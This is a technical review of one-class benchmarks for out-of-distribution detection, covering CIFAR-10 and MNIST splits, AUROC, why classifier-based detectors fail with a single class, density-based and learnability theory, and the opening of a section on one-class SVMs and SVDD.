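# One-Class Benchmarks for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Why They Call for Unsupervised Methods

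## How a labelled dataset becomes a one-class benchmark

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not belong with the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A one-class benchmark is one way to measure how well a detector does this. A researcher takes a labelled dataset, trains the detector on examples of a single class, and tests whether it can tell new examples of that class from examples of all the other classes.

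Detection is needed because most models are built on the assumption that inputs after training will come from the same distribution as the training data, and that assumption fails in use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. A more serious example in the survey is a self-driving car that meets a scene absent from its training data and should hand control back to the driver. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". *One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) points out that a program built to separate fruit from vegetables will put a cat in one group or the other. A detector adds the missing output by giving each input an anomaly score, which should be higher the more likely the input is to be an outlier, meaning an example from outside the normal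 data (also called an "anomaly" or "OOD example"). The outliers of interest usually differ from the normal data in what they depict, which researchers call semantic shift, and not merely in camera, style or noise.

Training a two-class classifier requires examples of outliers as well as normal data, and Khan and Madden describe several situations where outliers are hard to collect. Readings from a machine in good order are plentiful, but most of its possible faults have never happened, and causing one deliberately could wreck the machine or injure its operator. In medical records, a patient who has never been tested for a disease cannot count as a healthy example, and the tests cost money. For a classifier that recognises personal homepages, whoever gathers the sample of "pages that are not homepages" brings their own biases to it. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking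 Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, describe the problem more generally as the difficulty of building a dataset that captures everything different from the normal data. They give this as the reason most work on anomaly detection is unsupervised, meaning that the detector learns from normal data alone.

Khan and Madden note that with only normal examples, one can estimate how often a detector wrongly rejects a normal input, but not how often it accepts an outlier. So even a method that trains without outliers needs some for evaluation, and a labelled dataset with several classes already contains them.

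### The construction

Take a dataset with K classes whose publishers have divided it into a training part and a test part.

1. Choose one class as the normal class, also called the in-distribution class.
2. Train a detector on the training examples of that class and nothing else.
3. Run the detector on the whole test set and record an anomaly score for every example. Test examples of the chosen class count as normal, and those of the other K − 1 classes count as outliers.
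4. Condense the scores into one number, the AUROC (defined below).
5. Do the same with every other class in the role of the normal class, and average the K results.

This is the one-class split, which many papers call "one-vs-rest". Researchers use the labels to select the training examples and later to evaluate the detector. The labels are of no use during training, because every training example has the same label and a classifier would have nothing to separate.

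CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the later argument, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. A run with "airplane" as the normal class therefore trains on 5,000 airplane photographs and ignores the other 45,000 training images. The test set contains 1,000 new airplane photographs and 9,000 outliers, such as cats, frogs and trucks. Ten runs, one for each class, give ten models and ten AUROCs, and papers usually report the mean.

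The mean can hide large differences between classes. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) repeated the procedure with ten random seeds per class, training a hundred networks for each of their deep detectors. The better of the two versions of their own method averaged 64.8% on CIFAR-10, but it reached 75.9% with ships as the normal class and only 50.8% with birds, which is hardly better than guessing.

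Over the ten runs, every test image takes both roles. A photograph of a frog is normal in one run and an outlier in the other nine, depending only on the choice of training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal definition that is also relative. A distribution $p_{\text{out}}$ is out-of-distribution with respect to $p_{\text{in}}$ if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region that contains more than δ of the probability of $p_{\text{out}}$ and a vanishing amount of the probability of $p_{\text{in}}$. The definition covers inputs together with their labels, so two classes that share no labels satisfy it automatically, however similar their images look.

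### AUROC

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is a relic of signal detection, and the quantity is simpler than it sounds. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, define it for this setting as the probability that an outlier has a higher anomaly score than a normal example. Writing s for the score, and counting a tie as half a success,

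$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})\big).$$

Suppose the normal class is "horse" and the test set has only six images. The detector ranks them from highest anomaly score to lowest: truck (0.9), ship (0.8), horse (0.6), deer (0.5), horse (0.3), horse (0.1). Pairing each of the three outliers with each of the three horses gives nine pairs. The truck and the ship each outrank all three horses, which makes six correctly ordered pairs, and the deer outranks two horses, which makes two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 89%.

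To draw the curve in the name, one lowers a threshold through the same list and, at each step, plots the share of outliers above it against the share of normal images above it. In the example, two thirds of the outliers are above the threshold before any horse is, then one horse is, then the deer. The area under the curve is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 8/9.

Only the order of the scores matters, so detectors that score on different scales can be compared directly. There is also no need to choose a threshold, a convenience that Perera, Oza and Patel (2021) mention in their survey *One-Class Classification*. A detector that ranks at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues report 40.9% for an older method, the one-class support vector machine, with cars as the normal class. A result below 50% means that the detector tended to rate cars as stranger than the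 frogs and ships it should have flagged.

Papers differ on whether normal examples or outliers are the "positive" cases. The choice doesn't affect AUROC as long as the direction of the score is reversed too. But it does affect some other measures, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, so a reader has to check the convention before comparing papers on those.

### The usual datasets

Besides CIFAR-10, researchers often build one-class splits from four other sources. MNIST consists of small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, and Fashion-MNIST, designed to replace it, shows clothes and accessories in the same format. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes with only 500 training images each, so researchers tend to use its 20 superclasses, which each group five related classes. One superclass contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, so it is a more varied normal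 class than a single CIFAR-10 category. The fourth source is a set of 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Runs | Training images per run | Normal test images | Outliers in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | about 6,000 | about 1,000 | about 9,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 20 | 2,500 | 500 | 9,500 |
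| ImageNet, 30 classes | 30 | 1,300 | 100 | 2,900 |

Hendrycks and colleagues built the ImageNet set in 2019, after their best detector had come close to solving the CIFAR-10 task. They chose classes with no obvious overlap (acorn, banjo, mosque, stingray, volcano) and avoided pairs such as "bee" and "honeycomb" that might appear in the same photograph. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so they collected another 50 for each. Older papers also use COIL100, which contains images of a hundred objects in different poses, with fewer than a hundred images of most objects.

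These datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Ruff and colleagues' 2018 detector scored between 88.5% and 99.7% on MNIST, depending on the digit, well above all its scores on CIFAR-10. Perera and colleagues saw the same pattern across the methods in their survey. They remarked that CIFAR-10 had long stopped being a challenge for ordinary classification, so a dataset that is easy with all the labels can evidently be hard when only one class is available.

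The protocol can vary even when the dataset is fixed. *OCGAN* (2019), a paper on a detector built from generative networks, lists two versions in use. The version above keeps the dataset's own split into training and test images. The other trains on 80% of the normal class and tests on the remaining 20% plus an equal number of random outliers. The change in the proportion of outliers should not affect the results much, because AUROC does not depend on it apart from sampling noise, but the detector does train on different images. Preprocessing probably matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the one-class support vector machine to raw pixels and got their 40.9% for cars. Ruff and colleagues got 63.8% for the same class, but they first normalised the contrast and compressed the images, and they also tuned the method on a small sample of test images.

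### Other ways to get outliers

Two other kinds of benchmark can be built from the same labelled datasets. In a cross-dataset benchmark, all of one dataset is normal and the outliers come from other datasets. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared codebase and benchmark suite, pairs CIFAR-10 with near outliers, from CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and with far outliers, which include handwritten digits, textures and photographs of places. The hold-one-out split reverses the one-class split: nine CIFAR-10 classes are normal and the tenth supplies the outliers, giving 45,000 training images and a test set of 9,000 normal images and 1,000 outliers. Research on open-set recognition, where a classifier must also reject unfamiliar classes, uses splits in between, such as six MNIST classes against the other four. All of these benchmarks have several normal classes, so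 a detector can use a classifier trained to tell them apart, which is not possible in the one-class split because it has only one normal class.

Turning a labelled dataset into a one-class benchmark is practical because it requires no new images or labels, and one dataset yields as many experiments as it has classes. The labels also let researchers score methods numerically, which is the reason Ruff and colleagues gave in 2018 for using classification datasets.

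A less obvious advantage is that the normal images and the outliers come from the same collection, at the same resolution, after the same processing. Cross-dataset benchmarks lack this advantage. In their OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that a detector could do well on early benchmarks of this kind by using superficial differences between two datasets rather than the content of the images. They add that more recent work concentrates on near outliers, where this is less of a danger. Cross-dataset benchmarks also need cleaning. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from the reduced ImageNet because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and another 1,305 from the photographs of places. Within a single dataset, the labels already separate normal images from outliers, to the extent that they are correct.

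Hendrycks and colleagues also value the split for its difficulty, arguing that the outliers lie close to the normal data. This is truer of some pairs of classes than others. When the normal class is "automobile", a truck is a near outlier and a frog is not, but both count equally in the score. There are also doubts about whether a cat among dogs is a sensible example of an anomaly.

### Origins

Accounts differ on who named one-class classification. Khan and Madden trace "single-class classification" to a 1975 paper by Minter, about a classifier that needs labels only for the class of interest, and "one-class classification" to a 1993 paper by Moya and colleagues. Other accounts credit a 1996 paper by Moya and Hush, but that looks too late because the 1993 paper already has "one-class classifier networks" in its title. Minter described the idea earlier, under a slightly different name. "Novelty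 detection" and "concept learning" were competing names in the 1990s.

An early version of the protocol appears in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, the 1999 report by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues that introduced the one-class support vector machine and is better known under Schölkopf's name. The method looks for a simple region of input space such that a new normal example falls outside it with no more than a chosen probability. The group tried it on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. In one experiment, they trained on zeros alone and then tested on zeros and the other digits. This was a one-class split, but it served as a demonstration and not yet as a benchmark. It covered a single class, without repeating the test for all ten and averaging the results. Khan and Madden describe a different digit experiment, a search for badly formed digits that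 are hard to assign even to their own class.

The recommendation to build anomaly benchmarks systematically from classification data came later, and Ruff and colleagues credit it to a 2013 workshop paper by Emmott and co-workers. Ruff and colleagues' 2018 paper then did much to standardize the format for images. It set out ten one-class problems on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, kept the original training and test sets, and reported an AUROC for every class and method. Later authors could compare their results with these, and Hendrycks and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 figures class by class a year later. Several other groups also published one-class results on images in 2018. In 2021, Ruff and colleagues described the split as a litmus test in virtually all papers on deep anomaly detection at the leading conferences, and they listed eleven examples.

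The benchmark suites now standard in OOD detection do not include the one-class split. The first version of OpenOOD has nine benchmarks: four cross-dataset ones, four that divide a dataset's classes into known and unknown groups, and MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects. The four standard benchmarks in version 1.5 are all cross-dataset. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a later survey, likewise describes OOD benchmarks as testing one dataset against others. The one-class split has remained in the related literature on anomaly and novelty detection, and Yang and colleagues' survey places it there, with MNIST as the example.

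The likely reason is that OpenOOD has a different purpose. It starts from a multi-class classifier and requires a detector that preserves the classifier's accuracy, whereas a one-class split has no classification accuracy to preserve. Of the 35 methods in OpenOOD's first version, only the four from anomaly detection can run on MVTec-AD, because its training images have no category labels. A one-class split of CIFAR-10 would also exclude any method that depends on category labels, since giving every training image the same label adds no class information.

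## Theory: why one class leaves only unsupervised detection

Many OOD detectors are add-ons to a classifier. The simplest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, flags inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence. It fails completely on a one-class split, as a few lines of algebra show.

### How a classifier fails with one class

A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes computes K numbers for an input x, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

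$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, and its negative serves as the anomaly score. Suppose a network trained on cats, dogs and trucks gives one photograph the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and a second photograph 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The second gets the higher anomaly score (−0.40 against −0.97). The method relies on classifiers tending to be less confident on inputs from outside their training data, as Hendrycks and Gimpel observed across a range of tasks. It works fairly well, and with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the normal data, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 91.4% over eight kinds of outliers, from random noise to photographs of places.

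Now set K = 1. The sum in the denominator has a single term, which is the same as the numerator, so

$$p_1(x) = \frac{e^{f_1(x)}}{e^{f_1(x)}} = 1$$

for every image and every setting of the network's weights. Training cannot change this. A classifier learns by reducing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y(x)$, where y is the correct class, and here the loss is −log 1 = 0 from the start. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y(x) - 1$, which is also 0, so the weights stay where they were. At test time every image scores −1 and every pair of images is a tie. In the formula for AUROC, the probability of a correct ordering is 0 and the probability of a tie is 1, which gives exactly 50%.

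Other scores computed from the logits do not make the method work. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common refinement, still gives a score of 1. The energy score, $\log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, reduces to $f_1(x)$, which varies from image to image. But the network learns nothing from the loss, so $f_1(x)$ is the output of a network with random weights.

One might instead train a yes/no classifier, with a single output g(x) and a probability of $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$ that the input is normal. With examples of both kinds, training raises g on the normal ones and lowers it on the others. With only normal examples, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-g(x)})$, and the network can reduce it by adding the same positive constant to every output. A constant output of 5 brings the loss down to about 0.007, and an output of 10 to about 0.00005. The resulting classifier labels both horses and trucks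 as normal. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason that one-class data need an unsupervised solution. In practice the outputs may differ slightly between images, so the AUROC need not be exactly 50%, but nothing in the training makes trucks score lower than horses. Some detectors designed for one class have a similar weakness. For example, Deep SVDD (Ruff and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to map normal images close to a fixed point, and without precautions the network can map every image there.

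Learning theory has a more general version of the problem. With examples of both kinds, and a family of classifiers that is not too flexible, any classifier in the family that fits enough training data will also do well on new data. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, study learning from positive examples only. The guarantee no longer holds there, since a classifier that labels everything positive fits the data perfectly. They also prove that for some families, a deterministic method can learn from positive examples, but only if it sometimes chooses a classifier that rejects a few of the training examples.

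### What "unsupervised" means

An unsupervised detector learns from normal data alone, without class distinctions, but it can still rely on that data being normal. Someone selected the 5,000 horses, so all of them are known to be horses. By contrast, a program that searches a bank's unsorted records for fraud must allow for outliers in its training data.

For this reason some authors call training on normal data "semi-supervised" and reserve "unsupervised" for training on unsorted data. Others use "semi-supervised" when the detector has both normal examples and a set of unlabelled ones. Hayashi and colleagues classify the task as a special kind of supervised classification. The choice of name does not affect the algebra above.

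The need for unsupervised methods also depends on what a researcher can add to the single class. The softmax fails because there is only one label, but a researcher can create more. Rotating every horse image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, for example, gives a network four artificial classes to tell apart. A researcher can also use other photographs as stand-ins for outliers, or use a network already trained on many classes. Unlabelled data help too, because they show where inputs other than horses occur.

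Hayashi and colleagues would not count all of these as learning from one class. They exclude methods that use real data from other classes, as well as those that use unlabelled data, which may contain other classes. They allow artificial data, whether generated from scratch or made by altering the training images. They concede that the distinction does not matter in applications, where the aim is to catch anomalies by any available means.

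### The half of the ratio that is missing

Suppose a researcher knew both the density of the normal data, $p_{\text{in}}$, and the density of the outliers, $p_{\text{out}}$. Take two test inputs, a and b, one normal and one an outlier. The odds that a is the outlier are $p_{\text{out}}(a)\,p_{\text{in}}(b)$ to $p_{\text{out}}(b)\,p_{\text{in}}(a)$. The best policy is therefore to rank a higher whenever $p_{\text{out}}(a)/p_{\text{in}}(a)$ is greater than $p_{\text{out}}(b)/p_{\text{in}}(b)$. AUROC is the share of such pairs in the right order, so no score can do better than

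$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

or any other score that puts inputs in the same order.

Enough normal examples make it possible to estimate the denominator, but they carry no information about the numerator. Ben-David and colleagues quote Leslie Valiant, who introduced the standard mathematical model of learning, as remarking in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants. Every one-class detector has to rely on an assumption about the numerator, whether or not its designers state it.

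A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the assumption. Let the normal data follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the anomaly score be the distance from 0. If the outliers follow N(3,1), the AUROC is about 0.97. This is the probability that a random outlier Y is farther from 0 than a random normal value X, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. The two are independent, and each has mean 3 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability 0.983. They have the same sign with probability 0.983² + 0.017², or about 0.967.

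Now let the outliers follow N(0, 0.1²), a narrow cluster in the middle of the normal data. The same score has an AUROC of (2/π) arctan(0.1), or about 0.06. It ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. More training data would not help, because the detector already has the normal distribution exactly right. A different score would help, but it would fail elsewhere:

| Anomaly score | Outliers from N(3,1) | Outliers from N(−3,1) | Outliers from N(0, 0.1²) |
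|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| The value x itself | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Closeness to 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The value x is the best possible score against N(3,1), and closeness to 0 is the best possible against the narrow cluster. Distance from 0 does about a percentage point worse than x on N(3,1), but it covers both directions. This makes it a sensible precaution if outliers lie far out, but it fails badly if they lie in the middle.

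This trade-off extends beyond bell curves. If the "outliers" were simply more horses, every score would have an AUROC of 50%. If we divide those horses into brown ones and all others, the AUROCs of the two groups, weighted by group size, must average 50%, so a score that beats chance on one group falls below chance on the other. This argument applies to outliers that resemble part of the normal data. It doesn't settle whether a score can do well on all outliers that clearly differ from the normal data. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) cites a related result that no test can beat chance against a completely unspecified outlier distribution.

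### Level sets and the assumption of uniform outliers

The most common assumption is that outliers fall where normal data are sparse. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) formalizes the phrase "anomalies are not concentrated" by measuring concentration relative to a reference distribution μ. Let h(x) be the density of the normal data relative to μ, meaning how many times as often inputs near x occur in the normal data as in μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ, and the remaining region, {h > ρ}, is a density level set.

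Defining "anomaly" therefore means choosing both μ and ρ. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly take μ to be uniform. These include Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as a sum of bell curves, and nearest-neighbour density estimates.

They also showed that finding a level set is the same problem as training a two-class classifier to separate normal data from samples of μ. If normal examples make up a share s of the mixture, the probability that an input x is one of them is

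$$\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s},$$

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. Choosing s = 1/(1 + ρ) puts the classifier's boundary at the edge of the level set. For ρ = 1/4, this means four normal examples for every reference example. The match also holds in the limit: a series of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error on this artificial problem if and only if the regions they accept approach the level set.

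In effect, μ replaces $p_{\text{out}}$, and a detector that flags low density is a two-class classifier whose outliers are hypothetical samples from μ. This justified the existing heuristic of training an ordinary classifier against artificial outliers, but only if those outliers come from a suitable μ. It also let researchers compare detectors on test data without real outliers, though the quality of the comparison depends on the choice of μ.

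In the one-dimensional example, with μ uniform between −10 and 10, the level sets are intervals around 0. The interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of the normal data. A detector that accepts only this interval catches 85% of the outliers from N(3,1) and practically none from the narrow cluster. Le Lan and Dinh note that infinitely many other regions also contain 95% of N(0,1). One is everything except the strip between −0.063 and 0.063. A detector that rejects only this strip has the same 5% false-alarm rate but catches 47% of the narrow cluster and less than 0.1% of the outliers from N(3,1). The normal data alone provide no basis for preferring one region to the other.

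Sampling an image's pixel values uniformly produces coloured static and almost never a frog or a truck, so the assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed is false for a one-class split of CIFAR-10. A density model of horses may still give trucks a low density, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### How re-encoding the data changes the answer

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on how one describes the data. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with sides of up to 2 metres. Half the tiles have an area below one square metre if the side lengths are uniform, but only a quarter do if the areas are uniform. Which sizes count as rare therefore depends on whether the tiles are described by side length or by area.

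Le Lan and Dinh build their case against density-based detection on this. They propose a principle: with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the verdict on an object should not depend on which of two equivalent encodings the detector receives. A photograph does not become an anomaly when someone saves it in another format without loss. Densities violate the principle. If an invertible function f re-encodes the data, the density changes according to

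$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

In the one-dimensional example, the density at 0 is 90 times the density at 3. If we replace each value with its percentile in the normal distribution, 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes 0.9987. This loses no information, but the percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1. Their density is the same everywhere in that range, so a density-based detector can no longer tell typical values from unusual ones.

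Le Lan and Dinh proved that an invertible re-encoding can do much more than flatten the density. For essentially any positive, continuous score, some re-encoding makes the density of each point equal that score, so re-encoding can produce any ranking of the points. Requiring the encoded data to follow a familiar distribution does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

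The same objection applies to the typicality test, a well-known repair that flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. The test relies on the fact that in high dimensions, almost none of a bell-shaped distribution's mass is near its peak. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions nearly all samples from a standard bell curve are about 55 units from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre. The test would catch a high-dimensional version of the narrow cluster. But it still uses densities, so every input passes after a re-encoding that makes the data uniform.

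How much this matters in practice is debatable. Le Lan and Dinh admit that people rarely choose an encoding to confuse a detector, but they reply that ordinary encodings are arbitrary too, since camera settings and image processing shaped them for other purposes. They constructed an image of mostly near-black pixels with a few scattered white ones, which a person would pick out as the anomalies. The white pixels all have nearly the same value, while the near-black ones spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger, so both have the same density. A detector with a perfect density model therefore flags only a particular dark grey. Others could reject the principle itself, arguing that a good encoding is a legitimate way to build in knowledge about outliers. Le Lan and Dinh would mostly agree, as their main demand is that researchers state such knowledge openly.

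The proofs also assume continuous data whose density is positive everywhere. Another explanation assumes that normal data and outliers do not overlap at all. It holds that models trained on CIFAR-10 fail to flag photographs of house numbers because their density estimates are inaccurate. The two explanations can both be true, since a detector can have both a poor density model and an unsuitable encoding.

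The ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ does not have this problem. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But using the ratio requires specifying a distribution for the outliers.

### When detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead studies which assumptions are strong enough to guarantee success. It considers an algorithm that trains only on normal data and must handle a collection of possible situations, each consisting of a normal distribution and an outlier distribution. Detection is learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error in its family of classifiers as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the collection. The paper defines learnability for AUROC in the same way. Its framework allows K normal classes, and several theorems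 are specifically about K = 1.

With no restriction on the collection, detection is not learnable by either measure, except in trivial cases. The bell curves above show why for AUROC. Suppose the collection contains two situations with normal data from N(0,1), the first with outliers from N(3,1) and the second with outliers from the narrow cluster. The training data are identical, so the algorithm must give the same answer to both, but the best outlier score is x in the first and closeness to 0 in the second.

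For error rates, the obstacle is overlap, meaning inputs that could be either normal or outliers, such as a CIFAR-10 image that might be a car or a truck. Whether to accept such an input depends on how common outliers are, which can't be learned from normal training data. Fang and colleagues proved that with one normal class and a standard neural network, a single situation with overlap rules out learnability when the proportion of outliers is unknown. They conjecture that some overlapping cases remain learnable with several normal classes.

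Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the family of classifiers meets three conditions: it can reject any given input, it can accept infinitely many inputs, and it has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees learnability. Fixed-size neural networks typically meet all three conditions.

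Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. Each has a catch when the normal data are a single class.

- **A finite number of possible inputs, without overlap.** With K = 1, and a family that includes the classifier that accepts everything and can reject any given input, detection is learnable if and only if the family contains practically every possible classifier. One can then accept exactly the inputs seen in training and wait until all normal inputs have appeared. Digital images do meet the finiteness condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, and the training set for one class has 5,000.
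- **A finite list of normal distributions.** Detection is learnable, for bounded inputs, if and only if each normal distribution has a single classifier that is close to optimal on the normal data and on every outlier distribution paired with it. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 make a finite list. However, the algorithm may be designed around the list, which amounts to knowing in advance which outliers go with horses.
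- **Bounded density.** An equal mixture of normal data and outliers must have a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed measure μ. For K = 1 and standard networks, under some technical conditions, detection is then learnable if and only if the family contains an error-free classifier for every situation. Here any region that μ covers and the normal data leave empty must contain outliers, so μ again supplies the missing information about them.

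Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic to explain why detectors often work. They ignore class labels, so their theorems apply directly to a single normal class. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where an algorithm always finishes but may need more data for some distributions than others.

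| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between normal data and outliers | Yes | Yes, if the normal data also fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and the normal or the outlier density varies smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the normal data also fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and a convex normal region in two or more dimensions | No | No |
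| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No, even with a known diameter |

The result for "no overlap" is stronger than Fang and colleagues' because it holds for every family of classifiers. It also refutes a conjecture from an earlier version of Fang and colleagues' paper, that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever the family contains an error-free classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample is a family with a VC dimension of 1, in which each classifier accepts the interval from 0 to 1 except for a single point. If half of the test inputs are outliers, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25% in every situation without overlap.

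The positive results use detectors that accept an input only when the assumptions guarantee it is not an outlier. If outliers are always more than a distance τ from normal data, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example. It will never accept an outlier, and as examples accumulate it will accept nearly all normal inputs. If the normal region is convex, the detector can accept the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex region containing them. This fails when nearly all the normal data lie on the edge of a circle, because the hull is then a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners. Requiring the normal data to have a density rules out such cases.

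For photographs, the distance rule looks impractical on raw pixels. Pictures of different horses usually differ in most of their pixels, so a small τ would make the detector reject nearly every new horse, and a τ large enough to accept them would probably accept deer too. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separating the classes by distance is more plausible in the internal features of a suitably trained network, which leaves the problem of finding those features.

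Ben-David and colleagues study a closely related rule, which accepts an input only if every classifier in the family that fits the training data accepts it. For intervals on a line, the rule accepts everything between the smallest and largest examples, and it works. For straight-line boundaries in the plane, the regions it accepts are polygons with any number of corners, a family with infinite VC dimension, and the rule fails. By a 1989 theorem that they restate, no other method can learn these boundaries in this sense from examples of one side, although they are among the easiest to learn from examples of both.

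These theorems all concern the worst case, as if an adversary chose the distributions after seeing the algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri note that nobody chooses them this way when testing detectors, and they suspect that an average-case analysis would be more favourable. In a one-class split of CIFAR-10, the outliers are always the other nine classes, and researchers know this when they design a detector. A high AUROC on such a split doesn't contradict any of the impossibility theorems, because it requires only that the detector's assumption about outliers suits those nine classes.

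## Experiments with detectors that enclose, reconstruct or model the normal class

One-class detectors differ in what they assume about outliers. Some draw a boundary around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it as a possible outlier. Others learn to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, on the assumption that they will reconstruct outliers badly. A third group estimates the probability density of normal data and flags unlikely inputs. All three approaches do well on handwritten digits and much worse on photographs.

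### Boundaries and spheres

The one-class support vector machine compares inputs through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x') = e^{-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2}$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A kernel implies a mapping φ into a space with many more dimensions, where the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals k(x, x′). In that space, the method looks for a flat boundary that separates the n training examples from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

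$$\min_{w,\rho,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle w,\phi(x_i)\rangle\ge\rho-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge0.$$

The vector w gives the boundary's direction, ρ sets its offset from the origin, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training example i falls short of the boundary. The anomaly score is $\rho-\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$. At the solution, w is a weighted sum of mapped training examples, so the score is ρ minus a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to those examples. Only the support vectors, which are examples on the boundary or short of it, have nonzero weight.

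Support vector data description (SVDD) uses a sphere instead. It looks for a centre c and a radius R that minimize

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2\le R^2+\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge0,$$

and its anomaly score is the distance from c. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent. Every mapped input then has length 1, so $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2 = 1+\|c\|^2-2\langle c,\phi(x)\rangle$, and ranking inputs by distance from c is the same as ranking them by similarity to c.

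The parameter ν limits the fraction of training examples that can lie outside the sphere. Shrinking R² by a small amount δ lowers the first term by δ, but each example outside adds δ/(νn) to the second. Shrinking therefore lowers the total as long as fewer than νn examples are outside. With 5,000 photographs of horses and ν = 0.1, at most 500 end up outside the sphere, and at least 500 are outside it or exactly on it. At ν = 1, all training examples have equal weight, and the score becomes an ordinary kernel density estimate, which averages the similarities to all of them.

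Khan and Madden report the objection that both methods use the origin as a prior for where outliers lie. *HRN* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) similarly describes the one-class support vector machine as treating the origin as its only negative example. With a Gaussian kernel, this is less arbitrary than it sounds, because it amounts to assuming that outliers are far from the training data. An input unlike all the training examples has an inner product near 0 with each of them, as the origin does.

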